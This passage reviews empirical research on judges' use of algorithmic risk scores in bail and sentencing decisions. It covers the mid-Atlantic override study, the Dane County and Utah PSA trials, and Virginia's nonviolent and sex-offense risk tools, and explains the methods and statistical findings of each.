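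Angelova and colleagues identify overrides by whether the defendant was ultimately released or detained. Someone who paid bail and went home counts as released, while someone who stayed in jail because the bail was too high counts as detained. Albright's Kentucky study instead counted any demand for money as a departure from the recommendation. By Angelova and colleagues' measure, judges detained 12 percent of the people whom the tool recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those whom it recommended detaining. Because the tool recommended release much more often, the two kinds of override were similar in number, with about ten harsh overrides and eight or nine lenient ones in every 100 cases.

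The scores still influenced the judges despite these overrides. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention. As at Kentucky's cutoff, the score the judge saw also changed at that point (here from 5 to 6), so the drop combines the effects of the score and the recommendation.

### Comparing a judge with the tool at the same release rate

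A judge who overrides a recommendation may agree with the tool about who is riskiest but want to release more or fewer people, or may disagree about who is riskiest. Only the second case involves a different prediction. To isolate it, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.

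Let *M* be the misconduct rate among the defendants a judge released, and let *A* be the rate the tool would have had if it had released the same share of defendants. The value of the judge's overrides is then

*M* − *A*.

A positive number means the judge's choices led to more misconduct than the tool's ranking would have. A judge who agreed with the tool's ranking but wanted more or fewer releases would get zero.

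Take 100 invented defendants. The judge releases 80 of them, and 12 of the 80 commit misconduct, so *M* is 15 percent. The tool would also have released 80, but not the same 80:

| Invented example | Tool would release | Tool would detain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | 70 people, 8 commit misconduct | 10 people, 4 commit misconduct |
| Judge detains | 10 people, outcome unknown | 10 people, outcome unknown |

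The tool would have released 80 people, including the same 70, with their eight cases of misconduct, and the ten in the lower left of the table. If two of those ten would have committed misconduct, the tool's total is ten, *A* is 12.5 percent, and the judge's choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points. If four would have, the judge and the tool have the same rate. If six would have, *A* is 17.5 percent, and the judge's choices lowered the rate by 2.5 points. Because of selective labels, we can't tell from the court's records which case is true.

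### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

Other judges' decisions can help to estimate the missing number, *A*. In this city, cases went to whichever judge was working that shift, so defendants arrested at the same time and place reached different judges more or less by chance. Each judge therefore saw low-scoring defendants with about the same average risk. If one judge had released all the low-scoring defendants he or she saw, the misconduct rate among them would be *A*.

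When no judge released every low-scoring defendant, the researchers estimated the misconduct rate at full release by extending the trend among judges who came close. Suppose that judges who release 80 percent of these defendants see misconduct in 11.5 percent of those they release, and judges who release 90 percent see it in 12 percent. A straight line through these points reaches 12.5 percent at full release. Applied to the tool's 80 releases in the example, that rate gives ten cases of misconduct. Eight came from the 70 people whom the judge also released, so about two would have come from the ten whom the judge detained.

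Angelova and colleagues repeated this step at many score cutoffs to estimate the misconduct rate under the tool at release rates from just under 70 percent to 100 percent. They then compared each of the 62 judges with the tool at the same release rate. They also adjusted for chance, since a judge with few cases can look very good or very bad by luck.

The result depends heavily on these comparisons between judges. If the researchers had assumed only that the detained defendants' misconduct rate was between zero and 100 percent, the share of judges doing worse than the tool could have been anything from zero to 98 percent. The result depends less on the trend being a straight line. When the researchers extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and made best- and worst-case assumptions about everyone that judge detained, at least 87 percent of judges still did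 worse than the tool. This range is so narrow because, at the lower cutoffs, at least one judge usually released everyone.

### Nine in ten judges did worse than the tool

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges released defendants who had a higher misconduct rate than those the tool would have released at the same release rate. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. The overall rate was 15.9 percent, so following the tool's ranking would have reduced misconduct by about 15 percent without jailing more people. In Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation of New York, the reduction was 25 percent. The studies used different outcomes, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a smaller gain makes sense in a court where judges were already using a good score.

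The tool was a simple points system. A more sophisticated model would have reduced the misconduct rate by only another 0.4 percentage points on average, so most of the possible improvement came from applying a ranking consistently, even a fairly crude one.

Another estimate is that 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. This estimate is much less certain than the 90 percent figure, with a margin of error of about 28 percentage points in either direction, compared with about 12.

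It also rests on a surprising estimate that the people judges kept in jail would have had a lower misconduct rate than the people they released. The researchers calculate that the rate would have been 14.7 percent if the court had released everyone, compared with 15.9 percent among those judges did release. Total misconduct would still have been higher. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, so there were about 13 cases of misconduct per 100 defendants, compared with nearly 15 if everyone had been released. The additional 1.5 or so cases would have to come from the 17 in every 100 defendants who stayed in jail, which implies a misconduct rate of only about 9 percent for them.

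This would mean that the judges jailed people who were safer than those they released. That is possible, but the margin of error around the 14.7 percent estimate is wide enough that the detained group's rate could be about 20 percent, which would make the judges better than chance. The conclusion that most judges ranked defendants less accurately than the tool is better supported.

The comparison is between the score alone and a judge who has the score. It doesn't measure how the same judge would have decided without a score. The Access to Justice Lab ran its randomized trial in Dane County to learn that. A judge whose overrides do harm may still make better decisions with the score than without it.

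### What set the better judges apart

The other 10 percent of judges did better than the tool, and luck does not seem to explain it. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, they found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves, after adjusting for statistical noise.

The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show exactly which ones beat the tool, so the researchers used a looser grouping to study how judges differed. They classed a judge as low-skill if there was at least a 90 percent probability that the judge had done worse than the tool, and as high-skill otherwise. The high-skill group therefore includes some judges who may have been only as good as the tool or slightly worse.

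The high-skill judges did not override the score less often. The two groups had similar release rates at every risk score and did not differ reliably in experience, sex, race, party or legal training. Police work was the only background that predicted performance. Former police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, though the margin of error was nearly as large as the estimate.

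High-skill and low-skill judges treated the information in the formula in much the same way. At a given risk score, both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release a defendant who was already on probation or parole, even though the score already accounted for that status. To see what each group added, the researchers used the formula's information to build a "predicted judge", a model of the group's own decisions, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done. The low-skill judges did worse than their model, as New York's judges had, but the high-skill judges did better than theirs, so some of the information that the formula lacked must have helped them.

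The written reports contain some clues about what that information was. Low-skill judges were less willing than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more willing to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, both of which did predict misconduct.

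Low-skill judges also reacted more to earlier cases unrelated to the defendant before them. In the four shifts after they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rates did not change detectably. Usually a different judge had released the person arrested, and the case gave almost no information about later defendants. Across all judges, the drop was 10 points for nonwhite defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. The misconduct rate among those released barely changed, so there is no sign that the extra caution helped.

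This supports the idea that judges become stricter when they see a release go wrong. But it doesn't explain why Kentucky's reform faded over several years, because release rates in the mid-Atlantic court were back to normal by the fourth shift.

Twenty-eight of the judges also answered a survey about what they considered when setting money bail. High-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances, while low-skill judges gave more weight to race. The sample is small, and judges may not describe their reasoning accurately, but their answers are consistent with the bail conditions judges set. At the same risk score, low-skill judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to require money bail. High-skill judges were about 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions.

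Angelova and colleagues treat a lower misconduct rate mainly as a sign of better prediction. But supervision or treatment may also prevent misconduct, so a judge could beat the tool by choosing better release conditions for the same people. The study cannot fully separate these explanations. The result is equally good for the defendant and the public either way, but better prediction would be a reason to give judges discretion over whom to release, while better conditions would be a reason to give them discretion over the conditions they set.

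### Whether the judges had other aims

All of this assumes that judges are trying to prevent pretrial misconduct. A judge may correctly predict that a defendant is risky but release her anyway because she is caring for small children. That decision reflects the judge's values and shouldn't be counted as a failure to predict risk.

Angelova and colleagues first reply that the law allows bail judges in this city to consider a fact about the defendant only if it bears on the risk of misconduct. The same method would not work for sentencing judges, who may also consider punishment and deterrence. The reply is a good answer to whether bail judges did what the law asks, but a weaker answer to what they were thinking, since they may have aims that the law does not allow.

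The researchers therefore tested several such aims. Some judges, for example, might care little about missed court dates and concentrate on preventing crime. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violence. The results were also similar when each kind of misconduct was weighted by its cost to society, with 91 percent of judges doing worse than the tool. This last test probably gives too little weight to the rarest and worst crimes, because the researchers used the lowest available cost in each category, which for crimes against people was the cost of an assault rather than a murder. A judge who would accept many missed court dates to prevent one killing could still look less skilled than he is.

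In a 2022 draft, Angelova and colleagues report that low-skill judges, those who did poorly on misconduct, widened the gap in release rates between white and nonwhite defendants with the same potential for misconduct, while high-skill judges generally narrowed it. The low-skill judges therefore do not seem to have accepted more misconduct in return for more equal treatment of racial groups. About a third of all judges produced a smaller racial gap than the tool would have, so overrides do not always widen racial gaps, even though they did in Kentucky.

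Finally, a judge might favor some kinds of defendants, such as the young or those facing minor charges. The researchers therefore compared judges with the tool within groups defined by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge. A preference for younger defendants cannot explain a judge's poor results among defendants of the same age. In every group, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the tool.

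These tests make it unlikely that different aims explain most of the result. They can't rule out aims tied to facts outside the data, such as sympathy for a parent or fear of a particular newspaper story. That fear is close to Albright's explanation for Kentucky, where judges require money bail partly to protect themselves from blame. A judge with that motive may predict misconduct accurately and still choose badly from the public's point of view. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that if judges had such aims, one could still conclude that they fell short of their legal mandate, but not that poor prediction was the only reason.

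### Judges who follow recommendations more often

A 2024 study by Anwar and colleagues for RAND, a research institute, compared judges who usually followed recommendations to release with judges who seldom did. The first group released far more defendants, with no difference in recidivism and smaller racial disparities in detention. The researchers conclude that the second group could follow the tool more often without harming public safety. RAND's summary omits the court and the years of the data.

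This broadly agrees with the mid-Atlantic study, but the two measure different things. Judges who follow more recommendations to release also release more people, so Anwar and colleagues are largely comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate constant and ask whether a judge chose the right people to release. Adherence can therefore look beneficial in Anwar and colleagues' study even though Angelova and colleagues found that judges who overrode the tool more often were no less skilled.

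The RAND result is also the more surprising of the two. In the mid-Atlantic court, the misconduct rate among released defendants was about the same for lenient and strict judges, so lenient judges, who released more people, had more misconduct in total. In the RAND study, Anwar and colleagues found no difference even across everyone assigned to a judge, as if the extra detentions had prevented no offenses. If the study's measure of recidivism includes the period after detention, one possible reason is that jail only postponed some offenses until after release, or made later offenses more likely by causing people to lose their jobs or housing. Another is that the two groups of judges had different kinds of defendants, since adherence varied with the area a judge represented and defendants may vary by area too.

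The studies' findings are more consistent on why judges depart from the score. Anwar and colleagues found that judges often departed from it because they penalized criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more heavily than the tool did. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* found that judges were more likely to follow a recommendation to release when the defendant had no prior warrants, although the tool had already counted criminal history and living situation. The mid-Atlantic judges did the same with probation and parole. In each place, judges appear to have counted some of the same facts twice, first through the score and again through their own reading of the file.

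A court could try to correct this by telling judges which facts the score already includes. Requiring judges to follow the score would reduce misconduct overall, based on the mid-Atlantic figures, but the court would lose its best judges' overrides. It could not easily exempt those judges, because the researchers could not reliably identify them even with more than three years of data.

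## The Dane County bail experiment

The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, to compare bail decisions made with and without a risk score. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, judges received the PSA in a random half of cases. Imai, Jiang and colleagues wrote in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) that they believe it was the first real-world randomized trial of a risk score's effect on judges' decisions. Their paper appeared in a statistics journal in 2023.

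### How the trial worked

A clerk numbered each case as it arrived. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if its number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors could not steer cases into either group because only the clerk knew which number came next. Since staff scored every case, the researchers also know what the PSA recommended when the judge did not see it.

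The printout showed the scores, the defendant's age and criminal history, and a recommendation from the county's decision-making framework. At a hearing of about three minutes, the judge (officially a court commissioner) chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires a promise to return but no payment. Wisconsin has no bail bond companies, so defendants must deposit cash bail with the court themselves.

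With or without the PSA, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defense attorney sometimes described the defendant's job, family and time in the area, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest or criminal record. The judge could therefore learn some of the information used in the PSA without seeing the PSA itself.

The Associated Press (2019) watched Commissioner Brian Asmus decide bail for a man who had missed a court date and had three pending misdemeanor cases, one over a fight with his fiancée. Asmus called it a close call and said, "I'll order a signature bond and go along with the Public Safety Assessment."

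The researchers followed defendants for two years, but the two main statistical papers use interim data on 1,891 people arrested in the trial's first 12 months. The data include only each person's first case, followed for one year. These cases are about 40 percent of those in the trial.

### More agreement with the PSA, but no less misconduct

The counts that Imai and colleagues publish show almost no overall difference between the two groups:

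| | Without PSA (943 cases) | With PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail, smaller amounts | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Cash bail, above about $1,000 | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New arrest | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent arrest | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The judge did respond to the PSA, but in opposite directions that canceled out. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) sorted the same cases by the PSA's recommendation. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge ordered one in 85 percent of cases without seeing the PSA and 89 percent after seeing it. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge required cash in 43 percent of cases without seeing it and 52 percent after seeing it.

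With the PSA, the judge's decisions matched its recommendation in about 76 percent of cases, but 70 percent would have matched without it. The PSA therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

The full trial confirmed this pattern. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the final report, describes modest shifts toward the PSA's recommendations. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, for example, 45 percent got signature bonds when the PSA was available and 58 percent when it was not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. The trial found no significant change in missed court dates, new arrests, violent arrests, days in jail before trial or measures of racial fairness. New arrests occurred in 28 percent of cases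 with the PSA and 27 percent without it.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. The other is that bail hardly affected behavior. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would commit misconduct on a signature bond but not with cash bail. If the PSA changed the bail decision in 6 percent of cases, and cash bail would deter 5 percent of those defendants, the PSA would change the behavior of only about 3 defendants in 1,000. In that case, even a much better score could not have reduced misconduct much.

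The county expanded its use of the PSA before these results were available. On January 3, 2020, staff began printing it for all eligible defendants in custody, according to the county memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019).

### Safe, preventable and risky defendants

An unchanged average could hide better decisions. The judge might have used the PSA to move cash bail from people who didn't need it to people whom it would stop from committing misconduct. Imai and colleagues therefore divide defendants into three groups by how they would behave under each decision:

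- Safe defendants would commit no misconduct under either decision.
- Preventable defendants would commit misconduct on a signature bond but not with cash bail.
- Risky defendants would commit misconduct under either decision.

A useful score should lead the judge to give signature bonds more often to safe defendants and require cash bail more often from preventable ones. The right effect on decisions about risky defendants depends on the burdens of holding them.

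No one can observe a defendant's group directly, because each defendant gets only one of the two decisions. The researchers narrow the possibilities by assuming that cash bail never causes misconduct:

| | No misconduct | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Safe | Preventable or risky |
| Cash bail | Safe or preventable | Risky |

Randomization helps with the half of the table that is still ambiguous. The cases with and without the PSA should contain the same share of safe defendants, and everyone who got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble is safe. If this outcome is more common with the PSA, the PSA led the judge to release more safe people. Defendants got a signature bond and had no new arrest in 52.4 percent of cases without the PSA and 53.1 percent with it. If about two-thirds of defendants are safe, the PSA made the judge about 1 percentage point more likely to give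 a safe defendant a signature bond, which is well within the range of chance.

Bail decisions change the behavior of preventable defendants only, so if misconduct falls when the judge has the PSA, the judge must have required cash bail from those defendants more often.

This shows the direction of each effect. To estimate its size, Imai and colleagues also assumed that their records contained everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's behavior. That assumption is doubtful because the records did not include what the lawyers said about jobs and families. When the researchers allowed for some unrecorded influences, the results stayed largely the same, though those for women became very uncertain.

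With this method, they estimate that 67 percent of defendants were safe, 13 percent preventable and 20 percent risky when the outcome was a missed court date. When the outcome was violence, more than 90 percent were safe. The PSA had little effect on decisions in any group for missed court dates or new arrests. For violence, it may have made the judge stricter with preventable and risky defendants, but the evidence is weak. Violent arrests were slightly more common with the PSA, which under the paper's assumptions would mean that the judge had become more lenient with preventable defendants.

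Stensrud, Didelez and Sarvet (2023), in *Discussion of 'Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making'*, object that the three groups rest on assumptions that no data could test. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to the discussants of "Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making"*, answer that a judge's goal is to prevent misconduct without being needlessly harsh, and that nobody can define needless harshness without asking what would have happened if the judge had decided differently. For instance, if a score led to more cash bail and less crime, the averages alone would not show how much of the extra bail was unnecessary.

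The reply explains convincingly why the groups matter, but their sizes remain just as hard to verify. The finding of little overall effect does not depend on those sizes, because it comes directly from the randomized comparison.

### Differences by sex and race

Women received signature bonds more often when the judge had the PSA, while men received them slightly less often. The published counts give these rates:

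| Share with a signature bond | Without PSA | With PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| White men | 75.9% | 73.4% |
| Nonwhite men | 71.3% | 70.1% |

The gap between women and men grew from about 5 points to 12. Imai and colleagues found a similar change among defendants with the same estimated risk. The change was statistically significant for preventable and risky defendants when the outcome was violence. The PSA seemed to make the judge more lenient with women in every risk group, so it did not help the judge tell safe women from risky ones.

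The data included only 400 women, and the increase in their signature bonds is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also looked at three outcomes, several risk groups and five age bands, and with that many comparisons some differences will appear by chance. They call the findings suggestive and warn that other factors related to sex could explain them.

The racial comparison included only men, because there were too few women to divide by race. The PSA had no significant effect on the gap between white and nonwhite men in any risk group. This result is more secure than the one for sex, because the full trial also found no change in racial fairness.

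### The judge alone, the judge with the PSA and the PSA alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues ask a simpler question that doesn't require the three groups. They consider only how a defendant would behave on a signature bond, and they count two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then commits misconduct, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it.

The researchers can't identify the second kind of error in any single case, but they can measure how the PSA changed its frequency. The two halves of the trial should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond, so if more of these people get signature bonds in one half, fewer of them face unnecessary cash bail in that half. In the counts for new arrests, unnecessary cash bail was 0.7 points less common with the PSA, and signature bonds followed by an arrest were 1.1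 points less common.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the PSA had no significant effect on either type of error for any of the three outcomes. They also looked for cases in which the judge would benefit from seeing the PSA, and found them only where both numerical scores were fairly high and the violence flag was present. Showing the PSA only in those cases would have cut the error rate by about 1 percentage point.

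The PSA did not make the decisions for any group in the trial, so a comparison with the PSA alone has to be indirect. Only the cases where the judge and the PSA disagree matter, because they make the same errors when they agree. In cases decided without the PSA's recommendation, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and their behavior after release is known. The judge required cash bail from another 89 people for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond, and it is unknown how they would have behaved if released on a signature bond.

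Suppose that 50 of the 195 were arrested again (an invented number). The PSA would have avoided those 50 errors but required cash unnecessarily from the remaining 145, so it would have made 95 more errors than the judge. If all of the other 89 would have behaved well, the PSA was right about them, and the difference shrinks to 6. If all 89 would have been arrested, the difference grows to 184. Nobody knows what the 89 would have done, but the judge makes fewer errors in either case.

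The actual calculation narrows the range further by using both halves of the trial. It shows that following the PSA alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did, whether or not the judge saw the PSA. The difference was especially large for nonwhite defendants. There was no clear difference in signature bonds followed by misconduct. The published version (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that replacing the judge with the PSA would make decisions less accurate.

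The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too was harsher than the judge and made more errors. Llama 3 is far weaker than the models of 2026, so this result is little evidence of what a current model would do.

These results may not contradict the mid-Atlantic study, in which the tool did better than 90 percent of judges, because that comparison held the release rate constant. In the Dane County cases where the judge did not see the PSA, the PSA recommended cash bail in 36 percent and the judge required it in 25 percent. The county's framework sets the point at which a score leads to a recommendation of cash bail, so the PSA's extra errors may come from a strict policy as well as from poor predictions. A more lenient framework with the same scores might have done better.

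### How much each error costs

Counting errors equally assumes that unnecessary cash bail is as bad as misconduct after release. To relax this, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate a weighted total,

*N* + *c* × *P*,

where *N* is the share of cases with a signature bond followed by misconduct, *P* is the share with unnecessary cash bail, and *c* is the cost of unnecessary cash bail relative to misconduct. If *c* is 2, one unnecessary demand for cash is as bad as two releases that go wrong.

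For missed court dates, the judge alone was clearly better than the PSA alone when *c* was at least 1.63. For violent arrests, the threshold was 0.35. Below these thresholds, it was unclear which was better. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any value of *c* from 0.01 to 100.

Many people would put *c* below 0.35 for violence, because they think a violent crime is more than three times as bad as an unnecessary demand for bail. For them, the trial doesn't show that the judge was better. The threshold is also low largely because violent arrests are rare. Almost none of the people given cash bail would have been arrested for violence without it, so the stricter decision-maker will usually make more errors.

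The lack of a clear win for the PSA is also weaker evidence against it than it seems. In the example above, the PSA could not be proved better at any value of *c*, because all 89 defendants whose outcomes are unknown might have been arrested, which would outweigh the 50 errors the PSA avoided.

This method also counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit misconduct on a signature bond, even if that person would do the same after paying bail. If cash bail would deter only 5 percent of defendants, much of the cash bail counted as correct prevented no misconduct.

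### One judge and one county

Both papers attribute the decisions to a single judge, although Griffin and colleagues and the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* refer to commissioners in the plural. Either way, the trial covers one court, and neither paper compares individual judges. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges differed greatly in how well they used the same information. A judge who already predicts misconduct well has little to gain from a score, so the Dane County result might not apply to a court whose judges predict it less well.

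The same judge decided the cases in both halves, so differences between judges cannot explain the results. But seeing the PSA in some cases could have changed how the judge decided the others, which would hide some of its influence. Imai and colleagues checked whether decisions depended on how many PSAs the judge had seen on the previous hearing day and found no sign that they did. Their test could reliably detect only a large effect, and it would miss slow learning over several months.

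When critics raised the problem of relying on one county, the researchers agreed that more evidence was needed and said they were running trials elsewhere. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports data from one of these, a trial of the PSA in four Utah counties with 9,855 first-arrest cases. Judges there decide from written files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained everything the judges saw, which removes one of the main doubts about the Dane County estimates. The researchers also drop the assumption that cash bail never causes misconduct, and add a "backlash" group of people who would be arrested again only if the judge required cash.

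Utah's judges were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations, whereas Dane County's were more lenient. When the PSA recommended release without cash bail, Utah's judges granted it in only 20 percent of cases without seeing the PSA and 28 percent after seeing it. Overall agreement rose from about 42 to 48 percent, almost the same increase as in Dane County but from a much lower starting point. Most disagreements in Utah were over people for whom the PSA recommended release, so greater agreement mostly meant more releases, and release without cash bail rose from 18 to 24 percent of all cases. About 16 percent of defendants in the group without the PSA were arrested again within two years, compared with 17 percent in the group with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

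## Risk scores at sentencing in Virginia

The bail judges in the previous studies were mainly supposed to consider risk. A sentencing judge may also consider blame, rehabilitation and the seriousness of the crime, so a judge who believes a high score can still have a lawful reason to give a light sentence. Virginia was the first state to make risk scores a formal part of sentencing, and its judges often departed from them in ways that suggest they had aims besides reducing risk.

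### Two tools with opposite purposes

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, required people to serve at least 85 percent of their sentences and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, the legislature asked a new sentencing commission to identify the lowest-risk 25 percent of drug and property offenders headed for incarceration, so judges could give them other punishments.

The commission built the Nonviolent Risk Assessment from the records of 1,500 people. The score predicts whether a person will be convicted of a new felony within three years of returning to the community. The original form gave points for the type of offense, sex, age, employment, marital status, recent arrests and earlier convictions and incarceration. Some courts began a pilot in 1997, and the whole state adopted a revised form on July 1, 2002. It covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud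 felonies who have no violent record and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison.

If the score falls below a cutoff, a probation officer or prosecutor checks the "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" box on the cover sheet. The alternative to prison can be probation or a shorter term in a local jail, and the alternative to jail is a sentence served out of custody. The original guidelines range remains valid, so a judge who ignores the box still complies with the guidelines and doesn't have to explain why.

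The second tool, which Virginia adopted in July 2001, covers sex offenses and permits longer sentences. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission built it from 579 cases to predict a new arrest for a sex offense or another crime against a person. According to the commission's 2025 annual report, a score of 28 to 33 raises the top of the guidelines range by 50 percent, a score of 34 to 43 raises it by 100 percent, and a score of 44 or more raises it by 300 percent, for example from eight years to 32.

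The commission set the nonviolent tool's cutoff so that the lowest-risk quarter of eligible defendants would fall below it. It expected about 85 percent of them to avoid a new felony conviction for three years. Judges would have had to follow every recommendation to divert that entire quarter.

### Effects on sentences and reoffending

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac evaluated both tools using the commission's records of felony sentences. They circulated a draft (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) before publishing the final version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024). The main analysis covers July 2000 to June 2004, from two years before the nonviolent tool's adoption to two years after.

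Stevenson and Doleac first compared defendants just above and just below the nonviolent cutoff, using 9,404 people who received scores in the tool's first two years. The published article's *Online Appendix* reports that those just above it, who had no check in the box, got sentences about 1.75 months longer, compared with an average of 10.7 months (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023). The draft reports that defendants just above the cutoff were also 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison. Age, criminal record and recommended sentence did not jump at the cutoff, so there is no sign that officials adjusted scores to get the result they wanted.

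The recommendation clearly mattered, but this comparison can't show whether the tool reduced incarceration overall. For that, Stevenson and Doleac compared the change in sentences for eligible defendants with the change for other felony defendants over the same period. With 64,675 cases, the appendix gives these estimates:

| Outcome for eligible defendants | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
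| Sent to jail or prison | +1.0 point | 1.7 points |
| Sentence length | +4% | 5% |
| New felony conviction within three years of sentencing | +0.8 points | 1.1 points |
| New felony conviction within three years of release | +1.6 points | 1.1 points |

Incarceration did not fall, even though the tool could only recommend less of it. The 2019 draft estimates that sentences became about 7 percent shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and 10 percent longer for the fifth with the highest. Judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation for leniency as a warning about the defendant.

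Moving jail time from low-risk to high-risk people should have reduced crime, but the results suggest that any reduction was small. The margin of error for convictions within three years of sentencing includes a fall of at most about 0.3 points. The increase in reoffending after release is statistically significant, but it is weak evidence that the tool made reoffending worse, because it is one of several measures and new felony charges over the same period show no clear change.

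One reason for the lack of improvement may be that the score predicted poorly. When a person who was convicted again is compared with one who was not, both picked at random, the person convicted again has the higher score only 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A much more complex model that Stevenson and Doleac built reached only 59 percent. The commission found a sharper contrast in a 2012 study. Garrett and Monahan report that 12 percent of low-risk drug offenders in that study had a new felony conviction within three years of release, compared with 44 percent of higher-risk ones. After the study, the commission replaced the form with separate ones for drug offenses and for larceny and fraud.

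### Shorter sentences for rape

After Virginia adopted the sex offense tool, people convicted of rape unexpectedly became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24 percent, according to the 2019 draft. Sentences for sexual assault, a separate category in the guidelines, went up. *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) attributes the difference to the design of the new rules, which raised the top of the recommended range for both offenses but raised the bottom only for sexual assault, making leniency harder in those cases.

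This explains why the two groups differed but not why sentences for rape fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from blame because they could cite it as a second opinion, and several judges said the same in interviews. Albright proposed the same idea for Kentucky, but in Virginia the protection would come from a score that carried no recommendation of leniency.

Judges might instead have learned from the score that these defendants were less dangerous than they had thought. Stevenson and Doleac find this less convincing because the form ranks people without giving anyone's chance of reoffending. Their argument is reasonable, but a judge who sees no increase for most defendants could still conclude that most are fairly safe. Sex offenses made up only about 3 percent of the felony cases, so the size of the drop is less certain than the results for the nonviolent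 tool.

### Youth as a risk and as a reason for leniency

On the original nonviolent form, being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's risk score, while having been incarcerated five or more times as an adult added nine. When the guidelines recommended prison, defendants under 23 were 15 percentage points less likely to count as low risk than older defendants with the same recommended sentence.

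Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they see young people as immature and impulsive and therefore less to blame for what they do. A 20-year-old's age thus raises the risk score but also gives the judge a reason to disregard the score.

The appendix shows how sentences differed among people with the same risk score, the same guidelines recommendation and the same judge in the tool's first two years. The percentages here are converted from its statistical estimates:

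| Defendant | Sentence compared with otherwise similar defendants |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 7% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 12% longer |

Part of the difference for young people could come from the way the form adds points. If a 21-year-old and a 45-year-old have the same score, the younger one usually has a lighter record, because being young adds points. A judge who looked only at the record would seem lenient toward young people. The guidelines recommendation also reflects the record, so comparing people with the same recommendation removes much of this problem, but perhaps not all of it.

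Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. The four versions of the simulation differ in whether diversion means no custody or a year in jail, and in the sentences they assign to higher-risk defendants. Sentences became shorter on average in every version. Incarceration fell by 7 to 19 percentage points in three versions and rose by 5 in the other, which gives higher-risk defendants the average sentence for similar defendants. That average is almost never zero, so this version probably counts people as jailed who actually got probation.

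Full adherence would have left young people much worse off compared with older ones:

| Change in chance of incarceration, compared with other defendants | What judges did | Full adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Under 23 | +4 points | +8 to +16 points |
| Under 30 | +3.5 points | +9 points |
| Black defendants | No detectable change | −2 to +3 points |

In the versions that change only the sentences of low-risk defendants, the age gap widens because more older people avoid jail. Young defendants therefore fare worse relative to older ones, without necessarily getting longer sentences. Judges prevented most of this widening, but the tool still made them somewhat harsher toward young defendants than they had been.

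The effect of full adherence on Black defendants depends on the version, and none of the estimated changes in their incarceration is statistically significant. But in the version with no custody for low-risk people, Black defendants' sentences became about 18 percent longer relative to those of others. In the 2019 draft, white defendants facing prison were 11 percentage points more likely to count as low risk than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Employment and marital status were among the largest causes of the gap in scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities when Virginia later removed both from the form.

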